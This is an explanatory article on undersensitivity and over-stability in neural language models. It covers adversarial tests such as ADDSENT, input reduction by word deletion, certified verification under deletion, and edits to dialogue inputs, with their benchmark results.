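# Over-stability and undersensitivity in neural language models

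## What does it mean for a language model to be too stable?

A language model is a program that takes in text and returns an answer, a label or more text, using patterns learned from a large body of writing. Researchers often test these models by altering the input slightly and comparing the outputs. A model is undersensitive if it keeps its answer when the alteration has changed the correct one. An older name for this fault is over-stability. The opposite fault, oversensitivity, is changing the answer when the correct one has stayed the same.

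Suppose a passage reads, "Ada Lindqvist directed the museum until the war began. It stayed shut through the fighting, and Jonas Berg took over as director when peace came." The right answer to "Who directed the museum before the war?" is Ada Lindqvist. Replacing "directed" with "ran" in the question doesn't change the right answer, so a model that switches to Jonas Berg is oversensitive. Replacing "before" with "after" instead makes Jonas Berg the right answer, so a model that still returns Ada Lindqvist is undersensitive. The first edit is meaning-preserving and the second is meaning-changing, but both replace a single word, so the size of an edit doesn't show whether it changes the meaning.

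Large language models still have this problem. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) tested six of them, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on altered versions of 50 programming problems from the practice site LeetCode. As the study removed more and more of each description but kept the problem's name, the models still passed 85% of the time on average. When a changed word altered what the program had to do, they adapted only 54% of the time.

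### The two errors, defined

The original input is x and the altered input is x′. The model f gives the answer f(x), and a competent reader h gives the answer h(x).

- Oversensitivity: h(x′) = h(x), but f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- Undersensitivity: h(x′) ≠ h(x), but f(x′) = f(x).

Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, define the same two faults for text classifiers, calling oversensitivity "fickle" and undersensitivity "obstinate", with a labelling oracle in place of the reader. They add two conditions: the model must be right about x, and x′ must come from a set of permitted edits. The first condition, f(x) = h(x), means that both faults are errors on x′. An undersensitive model returns f(x′) = f(x) = h(x) although h(x′) is different, and an oversensitive model returns a label other than f(x) although h(x′) = h(x) = f(x). The second condition is needed because, without a limit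 on edits, any ordinary misclassified input would qualify, as Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* for excessive invariance, the parallel fault in image classifiers.

If a model changes its answer after a meaning-changing edit but the new answer is wrong, the error is not undersensitivity. A test that only counts wrong answers after the edit can't distinguish this error from undersensitivity.

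"No answer" is one of the possible values of h. If "museum" is changed to "library" in the invented question, the passage no longer contains an answer. The reader abstains, and a model that still returns Ada Lindqvist is undersensitive. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports a test of five models on factual questions with the referent (the person or thing in question) removed. The models asked for clarification on 33.7% of these prompts, answered correctly on 31.8%, and answered incorrectly on 34.5%. Abstention was the right response to every prompt whose remaining wording did not reveal the answer.

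That proviso raises a general difficulty, because someone has to establish what h is. Programs that make edits from word lists often get it wrong. Chen and colleagues give the example of "the whole race of human kind", where replacing "race" with its dictionary synonym "competition" alters the meaning. Conversely, replacing a word with its antonym can leave the correct answer unchanged. A speaker who calls the weather great and proposes going out to have fun is recommending outdoor activities, and still is if "great" becomes "bad". *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026), a test of medical triage advice, uses a majority vote. Several clinicians judged each case before and after a rewording, and the analysis kept only the cases where the majority verdict stayed the same. On one of the three triage questions, a Qwen model's accuracy on those cases still fell from 78.5% to 67.1% when the text used colourful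 language. A change in clinical content is unlikely to explain that drop. Keeping the cases where the verdict changed would give a test of undersensitivity.

### Why ordinary test accuracy shows neither

Test accuracy is the share of right answers over a fixed set of inputs, each scored alone. Undersensitivity and oversensitivity describe how a model behaves on pairs of inputs, and a normal test set contains x without its partner x′. Suppose a test consists of a thousand "who" questions, each about a passage that names exactly one person. A model that returns the only name in the passage scores 100%. It would return the same name if "before" became "after" or if the question were about somebody else, but no item in the test checks for this. Accuracy can miss oversensitivity too, since a model may handle the one wording in the test and fail on its paraphrases. A lower score doesn't help much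 either, because an error on a single input does not show how the answer would have changed if the input were edited.

In this example, the answer is the only name available. That cue is a shortcut, because it predicts the right answer in the data but isn't what makes that answer right. Real datasets contain subtler shortcuts.

### Tasks and scores

Much of the early evidence comes from extractive reading comprehension, in which a model answers a question by selecting a stretch of a given passage, called a span. The best-known dataset for this task is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016). Crowdworkers wrote its 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and highlighted the answers. Most later work uses version 1.1.

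Two scores are standard, and both ignore punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". Exact match is the percentage of predictions that are identical to a reference answer. F1 gives credit for partial overlap. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of predicted words that are in the reference) and recall (the share of reference words that are in the prediction). If the reference is "monsoon trough" and the model returns "movement of the monsoon trough", two of the four counted words in the prediction are in the reference, so precision is 0.5. Both reference words are in the prediction, so recall is 1. F1 is then 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67, while exact match is 0. If a question has several reference answers, the highest F1 is used. The final score is the average over all questions, usually given out of 100.

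Every question in SQuAD 1.1 has an answer in its paragraph. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) observed that a model therefore only has to select the span that seems most related to the question, and never has to check that the text supports it. The paper introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions. Crowdworkers wrote these to fit the paragraph's topic and made sure the paragraph contained a plausible wrong answer. One question is what a 1937 treaty was called. The paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, but it does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which is the plausible wrong answer. A model scores 1 on an unanswerable question if it abstains and 0 if it answers. A system that always abstained would score 48.9 F1 on the test set, compared with 66.3 for the best model of the time and 89.5 for humans. About half of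 the wrong answers that models gave to unanswerable questions exactly matched the planted ones.

In a sample of 100 of these questions, half were unanswerable because of a negation, an antonym, or a swapped name, number or date, which are much the same changes that a meaning-changing edit makes. SQuAD 2.0 does not pair them with answerable originals, so its scores do not measure undersensitivity directly, but models trained on it can abstain and learn when to do so. In *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020) built a search for altered questions that leave a model's answer unchanged. They treat their results on SQuAD 1.1 as hard to interpret because a model that cannot abstain has no defined right response to an unanswerable question.

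*NewsQA* (Trischler, Wang and colleagues, 2016) has 119,633 questions on 12,744 CNN articles. The question writers saw only each article's headline and summary points, so some of their questions asked for information the article didn't contain. Annotators agreed that 9.5% of the questions had no answer in the text.

Natural language inference is the other main task. A model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither (the "neutral" label). The usual datasets are SNLI, whose premises are image captions, and MNLI, which draws on many genres of speech and writing. The task is closely related to question answering. *Transforming Question Answering Datasets* (2018) turned questions and their answers into declarative sentences to produce over 500,000 inference examples.

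An example from Chen and colleagues shows both errors on this task. The premise is that employers are still driving, and the hypothesis is that employers have continued to operate motor vehicles. The model labelled the pair as entailment with 99.3% confidence, which is the probability it assigned to that answer. When "employee" replaced "employers" in the hypothesis, the premise no longer supported it, but the model kept the label and its confidence rose to 99.5%. Synonym swaps changed the label to neutral, with 94.7% confidence. This is weaker evidence of an error, because the swaps produced the ungrammatical phrase "have incessant to operate", and it is unclear how a reader should interpret it.

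### Models and searches

The model in that example was BERT, which its developers trained on general text and researchers then fine-tuned, meaning they trained it further on thousands of labelled examples of one task. A fine-tuned classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels and gives each a probability, so f(x) and its confidence are easy to read off. A prompted large language model instead gets its instructions in words, often with no task-specific training, and writes a reply. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (2026) gets a label from such a model in two ways. The first compares the model's scores for the candidate labels. The second searches the generated text for a label and records none if it finds several or none at all. Only the first gives a confidence directly, and with the second, f(x) may have no value. Results on the two kinds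 of model are therefore not always directly comparable.

Several of the tests use beam search to look for damaging edits. Suppose a question allows 1,000 one-word edits. Three edits in a row then give about a billion candidates, too many to try. A beam search of width 5 scores the 1,000 single edits, for instance by the probability that the model still gives its old answer, and keeps the best five. It tries 1,000 further edits on each of those, keeps the best five results, and repeats the step for the third edit. This takes 11,000 evaluations in total. Because the search drops any candidate that begins with an unpromising edit, it can miss damaging combinations that exist.

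### The origin of "over-stability"

*Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* (Jia and Liang, 2017) introduced the term "overly stable" to natural language processing, for models that treat sentences with different meanings as the same. Work on images had shown the opposite problem, oversensitivity, in which noise too faint to see could change a classifier's label. Jia and Liang argued that text differs from images because most small edits to a sentence change its meaning. For example, an overly stable model would treat "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" the same as "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881", which shares most of its words but reports a different event.

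The ADDSENT test uses a four-step procedure to add one sentence to the end of a SQuAD passage. In the leading example, the passage states that John Elway won Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38, and the question is "What is the name of the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII?"

1. A program alters the question so that the passage's answer no longer fits it. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with words of similar use. Here 38 becomes 37, and Super Bowl XXXIII becomes Champ Bowl XXXIV.
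2. The program picks a fake answer of the same type as the true one from a fixed list of 26 types. For a person the fake answer is always Jeff Dean.
3. About 50 hand-written rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement, in this case something like "Jeff Dean is the name of the quarterback who was 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV".
4. Five crowdworkers each repair the statement, and three others discard any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the true answer. The published sentence is "Quarterback Jeff Dean had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV." The jersey presumably came from a crowdworker.

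ADDSENT then tries each surviving version on the model and keeps the one that lowers its score the most. In the example, the model BiDAF switched its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published models, average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Human F1 also fell, from 92.6 to 79.5, but much of that drop comes from picking the worst of several attempts. When one approved sentence was chosen at random instead, humans scored 89.2, while the four models that Jia and Liang studied most closely averaged about 43.

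Taken as a whole, this result is oversensitivity by the definitions above, because the added sentence leaves the right answer unchanged, h(x′) = h(x), but the model's answer changes. The model is over-stable in how it handles the added sentence, which answers a near-copy of the question but which the model accepts as an answer to the question itself. Jia and Liang inferred this over-stability and did not measure it, though their error analysis supports the inference. In 96.6% of failures, the four models chose a span from the added sentence. The models also did better on short questions, where changing one word removes much of the resemblance between the question and the added sentence.

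Another of their tests appended ten common English words, chosen by a search to lower the models' scores, with no attempt to echo the question. Average F1 for the same four models still fell from 75.7 to 46.1. That drop cannot be explained by models mistaking a near-copy for the question, so a fall in F1 after text is added does not by itself measure over-stability.

Jia and Liang proposed a more direct test, which is to edit an input so that its meaning changes and see whether the output stays the same. Niu and Bansal (2018), in *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, ran this kind of test on models trained on technical-support chats. They also tested edits that should not affect the reply. To change the meaning, they negated the main verb ("I want some coffee" became "I don't want some coffee") or replaced a word with its antonym, such as "install"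 with "uninstall". They then compared the new reply with the reference reply to the original message. If a model responds to the edit, its new reply should match that reference less closely. For one of their models, F1 on technical verbs was 5.94 before the edits, 6.06 after negation and 5.85 after antonyms, with no significant difference. The scores were already so low that they had little room to fall, so this result is weak evidence on its own. Welbl and colleagues could check directly whether f(x′) = f(x) because they studied reading comprehension, where the answer is a single span.

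## How much of a text can be deleted before the model's answer changes?

Deleting words is the simplest way to remove information from an input, and it needs no dictionary or list of names. If a reader could no longer justify the original answer without the deleted words, a model that still gives it is undersensitive. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) introduced a procedure based on this idea, called input reduction, which deletes words one at a time, least important first, as long as the model's answer stays the same.

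The idea of deleting words came from research on explaining predictions. One common explanation is a heatmap that highlights the words a prediction depends on most. If such heatmaps are right, deleting the least influential words should leave a short text that still supports the answer. The remaining text was usually nonsense, but the model still gave the same answer.

### The procedure

Write P(y | x) for the model's confidence in its answer y when the input is x. The importance of the word xᵢ is the confidence that the model loses without it:

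g(xᵢ | x) = P(y | x) − P(y | x without xᵢ)

A large positive value means confidence falls sharply when the word is removed. A negative value means the model's confidence rises. Input reduction then works as follows.

1. Run the model on the full input and record its answer y.
2. Compute the importance of every word that remains.
3. Delete the word with the lowest importance.
4. Run the model again. If it still answers y, go back to step 2. If not, restore the last word and stop.

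The deletion process does not use the correct answer. The model's answer stays the same throughout, so its accuracy is the same on the reduced inputs as on the full ones.

Step 2 is slow if done literally, since a twelve-word question needs twelve runs of the model, each with one word missing. Feng and colleagues instead used the gradient, which measures how the output responds to small changes in each word's vector. The dot product of a word's vector and its gradient estimates how much the output would change if the vector shrank to zero, which stands in for deleting the word. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for all the words. In their experiments, the words chosen for deletion this way were the same as those chosen by the full calculation.

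Always deleting the least important word doesn't necessarily produce the shortest text, so the method uses a beam search that may delete any of the k least important words at each step, with k set to 5. The beam narrows as the text gets shorter. When L words are left, its width is L − 3, but never more than 5 or less than 1.

### One question, step by step

A SQuAD passage says that, before the Super Bowl, the Panthers used a practice facility at San Jose State and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. Asked where the Broncos practised, the model DrQA correctly answers "Stanford University". DrQA predicts the beginning and end of the answer separately, with a confidence for each.

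| Word deleted | Question that remains | Start | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Broncos | Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| the | Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| for | Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Bowl | Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| the | Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
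| Where | did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

DrQA chooses the span with the highest product of the two numbers. For "Stanford University", that product is 0.80 on the full question and 0.81 after "Broncos" is deleted, so the importance of "Broncos" is about −0.01. But "Broncos" is the only word that distinguishes the two teams. From this first deletion onwards, a reader cannot know which team the question is about and could at best guess between two practice sites. The product stays between 0.80 and 0.85 for five deletions in a row. It falls to 0.20 only when "Where" is deleted, and even then the model's answer is still "Stanford University".

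That last step shows a weakness in the procedure as a measurement. The stopping rule depends only on the answer, so a fragment counts as a successful reduction even if the model's confidence in that answer is very low. The length figures therefore need to be read together with the confidence figures.

The example also shows how the procedure arrives at nonsense. The procedure recalculates each remaining word's importance after every deletion, and the ranking can shift abruptly. In a question about which company won a free advertisement through a QuickBooks contest, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after a single unimportant word was deleted. A heatmap of the original question would not show this shift.

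### How short the inputs became

Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on three tasks. For SQuAD, they shortened the question and left the passage alone. For natural language inference on SNLI, they shortened the hypothesis and kept the premise. For visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about a picture, they shortened the question. The shortened questions and hypotheses averaged 2.27 words on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on visual question answering.

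The model's confidence was slightly lower on the fragments than on the full inputs for SQuAD and SNLI, and higher for visual question answering. In one SQuAD example, a question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on was reduced to the single word "did", and confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91. In an SNLI example, the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street" was reduced to "dancing". The model still labeled it a contradiction of a premise about a man and woman dancing in the street, though its confidence fell from 0.977 to 0.706. The fragment agrees with the premise, so the label is wrong, not just unsupported.

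Image classifiers behave similarly. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found that they could mask 95% of a small photograph and still get a confident, correct label.

### What people could do with the fragments

When a model gives the same answer after words are deleted, that is evidence of a fault only if the deleted words mattered. To check whether they did, Feng and colleagues took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. One group of crowdworkers answered the full versions and another answered the reduced ones. In a separate comparison, workers saw the original next to two shortened versions of equal length, one from input reduction and one from random deletion, and said which shortened version they preferred.

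| Task | Human score, full input | Human score, reduced input | Preferred reduced to random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (F1) | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70% |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31% |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64% |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87% |
| Visual question answering | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60% |

On SQuAD, people lost most of their ability to answer when they saw only the reduced questions, and they preferred these to random ones only about half the time. The model scored 100% on the same fragments, but only because the researchers had chosen examples it got right and a procedure that preserved its answers. The drop in the human score is more informative because it shows that the deleted words carried information readers need.

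Neutral items in SNLI are an exception, because human accuracy on them fell by less than three points. Readers may naturally choose "neutral" when a fragment contains too little to settle anything, and that choice would match the original label. For such items, h(x′) = h(x) in the notation used earlier, so a model that keeps its answer has made no mistake. The same may be true of some contradictions. If a premise describes people asleep, the single word "running" is enough to contradict it. The average of 1.50 words on SNLI therefore combines real undersensitivity with cases where the original label still fits. The entailment items are much clearer evidence of undersensitivity, because human accuracy on them fell below the one in three expected from guessing.

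### Pretrained models and large language models

DrQA and the SNLI model lacked the kind of large-scale pretraining that BERT introduced. Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, repeated the experiment with two pretrained models, BERT and XLNet, on six question-answering datasets whose questions averaged between 7.6 and 19 words. BERT still gave the same answers when the questions were cut to an average of 1.2 to 2.3 words, depending on the dataset, and XLNet did so at 1.1 to 2.7 words. On SQuAD, BERT was more confident with the fragment than with the full question in 85% of cases. The most common fragment on SQuAD was the empty string, so in 40% of cases the model gave the same answer with no question at all.

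Longpre and colleagues also tested people on 100 SQuAD questions. People gave exactly the right answer to 82.3% of the full questions, 32.0% of BERT's fragments, 26.0% of XLNet's and 17.0% of randomly shortened questions. BERT's fragments seem to carry somewhat more information than the random ones, which qualifies the earlier finding that people could hardly tell the difference. The nine-point gap between XLNet's fragments and the random ones could be chance, because the test used so few questions.

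For large language models, the closest recent evidence comes from deleting a whole class of words instead of searching for the least important ones. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, removed every noun from natural language inference items and gave the result to eight large language models and to older fine-tuned models. Earlier work had found that people struggle to label many such items. The study reports the share of above-chance performance that survives:

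R = 100 × (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy on full text − chance)

With three labels, chance is 33.3%. Mistral Large 3 scored 80.7% on full MNLI items and had an R of 36, meaning its accuracy was about 50% without nouns. Among all the systems that answered without reasoning first, R ranged from 36 to 72 on MNLI but only from 14 to 29 on ANLI, whose writers set out to fool strong models. Grok 4.7, the one reasoning model in the study, had an R of 43 on MNLI and 38 on ANLI, but the test covered only 400 items per task. The difference between the datasets suggests that much of the above-chance accuracy that remains on MNLI comes from cues in how people wrote its items.

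R measures how much accuracy remains after words are deleted, which is different from how often a model keeps its answer. When nouns were deleted, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one label to 87% of MNLI items, up from 52% on the full text. A model that always defaults to one label keeps its answer on every item it had already given that label, whether or not the remaining words support it, and changes its answer on all the others. Neither R nor the number of unchanged answers can show whether a model defaulted to a label or judged the text.

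Deletion can also leave a large language model's output unchanged for good reasons. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) applied a similar greedy deletion to ordinary Wikipedia passages, counting a deletion only if Pythia-6.9B's continuation of the passage stayed identical word for word. On average they could remove 61% of the tokens (words and parts of words). This test is stricter than keeping a label, since a whole phrase has to stay the same. But a continuation has no single right answer, and many of the deleted tokens were modifiers, function words and punctuation marks that a reader might not miss either. The sample was also selective, as the researchers had managed to reproduce the continuation of each of its 208 passages from an artificial ten-token prompt.

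In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026) shortened a prompt that uses a worked example to show a model how to turn programming requests into logical formulas. They used delta debugging, a software testing method that cuts the text into chunks and checks whether one chunk alone, or everything except one chunk, still produces the same output. It keeps any smaller version that works and cuts more finely when none does. Across six models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, it removed an average of 65.3% of the worked example's characters without changing the formulas the models produced. It mostly removed prose that repeated the example's logical structure, leaving mostly the structure itself. The requests stayed intact, so the correct formulas were still the same and the models were right not to change their output. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning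 Tokens?* reports a comparable pattern for a model's own written reasoning, where greedy deletion tended to preserve symbolic calculations and remove the surrounding language earlier.

### What should a model do with nonsense?

These cases raise an objection to deletion tests in general. Nobody would ask "Where did practice Super?", and no correct response to it has been defined. Welbl and colleagues raised this objection in their reading-comprehension paper, against both input reduction and an earlier paper with Welbl as first author. They argued that reduced inputs are usually unnatural, and that it is unclear what behaviour to expect from a model on unnatural text.

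The objection is especially strong for DrQA. Feng and colleagues used SQuAD 1.1, so the model could not abstain. It had to return something for "Where did practice Super?", and one of the two practice sites was a sensible guess, so keeping "Stanford University" is hardly an error in itself. But a product of 0.84 is far too confident when nothing favors one site over the other.

That earlier paper, Welbl, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Verified Robustness under Text Deletion Interventions*, had already given a partial reply along these lines. It leaves open how a model should answer a fragment, and requires only that deletion should never make the model surer of the answer it gave to the full text. If X(x) is the set of all texts that one can make by deleting words from x, the requirement is:

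P(y | x′) ≤ P(y | x) for every x′ in X(x)

Here y is the model's answer to the full text. The paper considered a stronger rule, under which confidence would have to fall steadily as more words are deleted, but adopted the weaker one because deleting an unimportant word may rightly change very little. Violations were common and large. For 20% of the SNLI test set, a beam search could delete 78% or more of the words in the premise while the model's confidence rose or stayed the same. The true share may be higher because a beam search can miss such deletions.

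The requirement avoids having to define the right answer to a fragment, but one problem is that confidence can rise for legitimate reasons. Removing a word such as "somewhat" makes a statement stronger, though Welbl, Huang and colleagues consider such words too rare in the data to matter. Removing distracting text may also justify higher confidence, since *Evolving Prompts In-Context* found that deleting parts of a prompt can improve a language model's performance.

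Neutral items are a more serious difficulty. A premise that has lost most of its words supports fewer conclusions, so a careful reader could well become surer that it neither entails nor contradicts the hypothesis. For these items, an increase in confidence can be correct and still violate the requirement. However, they make up only about a third of SNLI, too few to account for all the violations. Under standard training, the model labelled 77.2% of the test items correctly, but only 3.4% were both correct and free of any violation that a beam search could find. About 74% of the test set was therefore correct but in violation, and excusing every neutral item would still leave about 40% of the test set.

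The requirement is also weak because a model can meet it while ignoring its input. A classifier that always returned "entailment" with the same confidence would satisfy it, since its confidence would never rise. Meeting the requirement therefore rules out only one symptom of undersensitivity.

### Proving the requirement for a given input

If a search finds one deletion that raises the model's confidence, the input violates the requirement. If it finds none, the input may still violate the requirement, because there are normally too many deletions to try. Each word can be kept or deleted, so a text of n words has 2ⁿ versions, which is 4,096 for 12 words and more than a million for 20.

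Welbl, Huang and colleagues instead calculated limits that hold for all the deletions at once. Their method, interval bound propagation, replaces each number inside the network with a range that contains it whichever words are deleted, then passes these ranges through the network layer by layer. Suppose a unit computes 2u − v, and over all deletions u lies between 1 and 2 and v between 0 and 3. The unit's output then lies between 2 × 1 − 3 = −1 and 2 × 2 − 0 = 4.

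At the end of the network, the ranges for the three label scores give an upper limit on the probability of the original label. If that limit is no higher than the model's confidence on the full text, no deletion can raise the confidence, which proves the requirement for that input. If the limit is higher, the check is inconclusive, because the ranges may be too wide. In the example, the only possible pairs of values for u and v might be (1, 0) and (2, 3). The true outputs would then be 2 and 1, and the upper limit of 4 would be double the real maximum.

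The network in the study was the decomposable attention model, a small model for natural language inference. It works in four steps.

1. It represents each word as a vector and computes a score for every pair of one premise word and one hypothesis word.
2. For each hypothesis word, it converts the scores into weights over the premise words that add up to 1. These are the attention weights. It uses them to form a weighted average of the premise vectors, and does the same in the other direction for each premise word.
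3. A small network combines each word with its weighted average and outputs a vector of positive numbers. The model adds up these vectors separately for the premise and the hypothesis.
4. A second small network turns the two sums into scores for the three labels.

Deleting one premise word leaves the scores between the remaining words unchanged, but each hypothesis word's weights over the premise no longer add up to 1 and have to be rescaled. A remaining word's weight w becomes w / (1 − d), where d is the deleted word's old weight. For instance, if a hypothesis word's weights over three premise words are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deleting the third changes the other two to 0.625 and 0.375, which keeps their ratio the same. Each remaining premise word's weights over the hypothesis don't change, because the hypothesis is intact.

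The method can thus calculate the effect of one known deletion exactly. To cover the deletion of any single word, it repeats the calculation for every position and records the smallest and largest value of each number. It then uses interval arithmetic to carry these ranges through the small networks that follow.

The number of combinations of deleted words grows exponentially, so the extension to many deletions uses two facts about the model instead of repeating the calculation for each combination. The first is that the weights of the remaining premise words add up to 1 whichever words are deleted, so each coordinate of their weighted average lies between the smallest and largest values of that coordinate among the premise vectors.

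The second fact is that all the terms in step 3's sum over the premise are positive, so every deletion makes the sum smaller. After a deletion, the sum is largest when only the smallest term is missing and smallest when only the smallest term is left. If three words contribute 2, 5 and 1 to a coordinate, the full sum is 8, and any deletion that leaves at least one word gives a sum between 1 and 7. These limits are exact for a single coordinate, but they can be loose for several coordinates together, because the method allows them all to reach their limits at once even when that would require different deletions.

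Verification is fast. For 300 SNLI items, it took 3 seconds, compared with 2 seconds for an ordinary run of the model, 505 seconds for beam search, and 45,674 seconds (nearly 13 hours) for an exhaustive search capped at 200,000 versions per item.

### How many inputs passed

With standard training, the method could prove the requirement for only 2.8% of SNLI test items. The figure rose to 18.4% when Welbl, Huang and colleagues used the interval bounds in training, penalising the model whenever the upper limit exceeded its original confidence. Both figures count only items that the model also labels correctly. The table compares these two models with one trained on the worst deletions that a beam search could find. Its last two columns cover only items of up to 12 tokens, which were short enough to search exhaustively.

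| Training | Accuracy | Proved | No violation found by beam search | Short items: proved | Short items: exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77.22% | 2.83% | 3.36% | 4.34% | 5.13% |
| On deletions from beam search | 76.09% | 5.48% | 23.76% | 5.13% | 31.90% |
| With interval bounds | 75.51% | 18.36% | 19.26% | 19.29% | 20.68% |

Loose bounds explain little of the low rate under standard training. Beam search found no violation in 3.36% of items, so the true rate is at most 3.36%, and the method missed at most about half a percentage point. Nearly all the other items that the model labelled correctly actually violate the requirement. The same reasoning applies to the model trained with interval bounds, where the gap is 0.9 points.

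For the model trained on deletions from beam search, by contrast, exhaustive search showed that 31.9% of short items met the requirement, but the method could prove this for only 5.1%. The model's true rate was higher than the 20.7% of the model trained with interval bounds, though its proved rate was far lower. A low proved rate can therefore mean either that a model violates the requirement or that its internal numbers produce wide ranges. Training with the bounds helps partly by making a model easier to verify.

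On SNLI, the proved rate rose from 2.8% to 18.4%, while accuracy fell by less than two points. On MNLI, whose premises are about six tokens longer, the proved rate rose from 7.8% to 17.4%, but accuracy fell from 60.0% to 45.0%. A classifier that always answers "entailment" with fixed confidence would be right on about a third of the items and would meet the requirement on all of them, so its proved rate would be about 33%, higher than any in the study. The proved rate is informative only for a model that is also accurate, which makes the SNLI result much stronger than the MNLI one.

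### Have the proofs reached larger models?

The decomposable attention model was already about five percentage points behind the best SNLI systems when the study appeared. Welbl, Huang and colleagues saw their work as a step towards verifying models such as BERT, and named two obstacles. BERT has many more layers, and the ranges widen with each layer until the upper limit on a probability is too high to prove anything. BERT also splits some words into several tokens, so deleting one word may remove more than one token from the input.

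As of late 2026, nobody appears to have proved the deletion requirement for a large language model. Research on verifying transformers, the family of networks that includes BERT and large language models, continues on related problems. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) aims to tighten the bounds on the step that turns scores into attention weights. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for certifying findings about models the size of GPT-2 and BERT-tiny, a miniature BERT, and reports results for BERT-tiny's attention heads. *BlockCert* (2025) covers models as large as TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter chat model, but it bounds how closely an extracted copy matches the original and explicitly gives no formal guarantee for all possible inputs.

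Some newer certificates involve deletion but guard against the opposite problem, oversensitivity to small changes such as typing errors. *CERT-ED* (2024) and *AdaptDel* (2025) run a text classifier on many copies of an input, each with tokens deleted at random, and combine the results into one prediction. They then calculate a number of edits up to which the prediction will, with high probability, stay the same. This does not protect against undersensitivity, because the certificate covers every edit up to that number, including those that change the meaning, and a classifier that never changed its answer would receive the strongest certificate.

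## Do models notice a changed word, a negation or a new word order?

A text with changed words can still be ordinary English with a clear right answer, unlike a text with deleted words. Several groups have made such changes by hand, by rule or with a language model, without searching for the edits that a particular model handles worst. Failure rates on these edits therefore reflect a model's typical behaviour better than failure rates from such a search would.

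An edit may still leave the right answer unchanged, so each result depends on how carefully the researchers checked their edits.

### Negated requests and random words in dialogue

Niu and Bansal tested two models on technical-support chats, negating the first verb of each message or replacing the first suitable word with its antonym. The models were VHRED, a recurrent network, and Reranking-RL, whose training penalised dull replies that would fit any conversation. Activity F1 is the score for technical verbs, and entity F1 is the score for technical nouns.

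| Model | Score | Original messages | After negation | After antonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VHRED | Activity F1 | 5.94 | 6.06 | 5.85 |
| VHRED | Entity F1 | 3.52 | 3.42 | 3.56 |
| Reranking-RL | Activity F1 | 5.67 | 5.61 | 5.68 |
| Reranking-RL | Entity F1 | 3.73 | 3.79 | 3.70 |

A stable score indicates failure here, because the reference is still the reply to the original message. If the message is changed to say that the user doesn't want to install a program, installation instructions are the wrong reply, but they match the reference as well as before. None of the eight changes in the table was statistically significant.

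These scores were already low, but VHRED's activity F1 on negated messages fell further, to 5.01, after more training that penalised the original replies to those messages.

Niu and Bansal averaged the word vectors in each reply and measured the cosine similarity between the replies before and after an edit, where 1 means that the two averages point the same way. For VHRED, the similarity was 0.69 after negation and 0.66 after antonyms, but only 0.58 after edits that replaced words with paraphrases and after edits that introduced grammar errors. VHRED's replies therefore changed more after edits that kept the meaning than after edits meant to reverse it. Because the replies changed, they do not meet the strict condition for undersensitivity, f(x′) = f(x), but the changes had little to do with the changes in meaning.

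The weak point is the edits, because the rule that made them didn't guarantee that each one changed the proper reply. Negating the first verb of "I think the driver is missing", for example, hardly alters what help the user needs. Niu and Bansal accept that some edits produce a request with no sensible action to take, but argue that the model should then at least respond differently, for instance by saying that it cannot help. That answers the objection for edits that reverse the request, but not for edits that barely change what the user needs.

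They found a more extreme case in DynoNet, a model for a game in which two bots each hold a private list and chat to find the one entry on both lists. On each turn, a bot either writes a message or selects an entry, and its partner sees the selection. With normal messages, the bots found the shared entry 94% of the time. When random words replaced everything except the names of entities such as schools and companies, they still found it 95% of the time. The words around the names evidently made no difference, so DynoNet presumably could not distinguish "all my friends went to Yale" from "none of my friends went to Yale".

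Completion rate is an insensitive measure, though, because the bots could find the entry through their selections alone. When the names were random too, they still succeeded 82% of the time, but took about 23 turns instead of 16.

### Shuffled sentences

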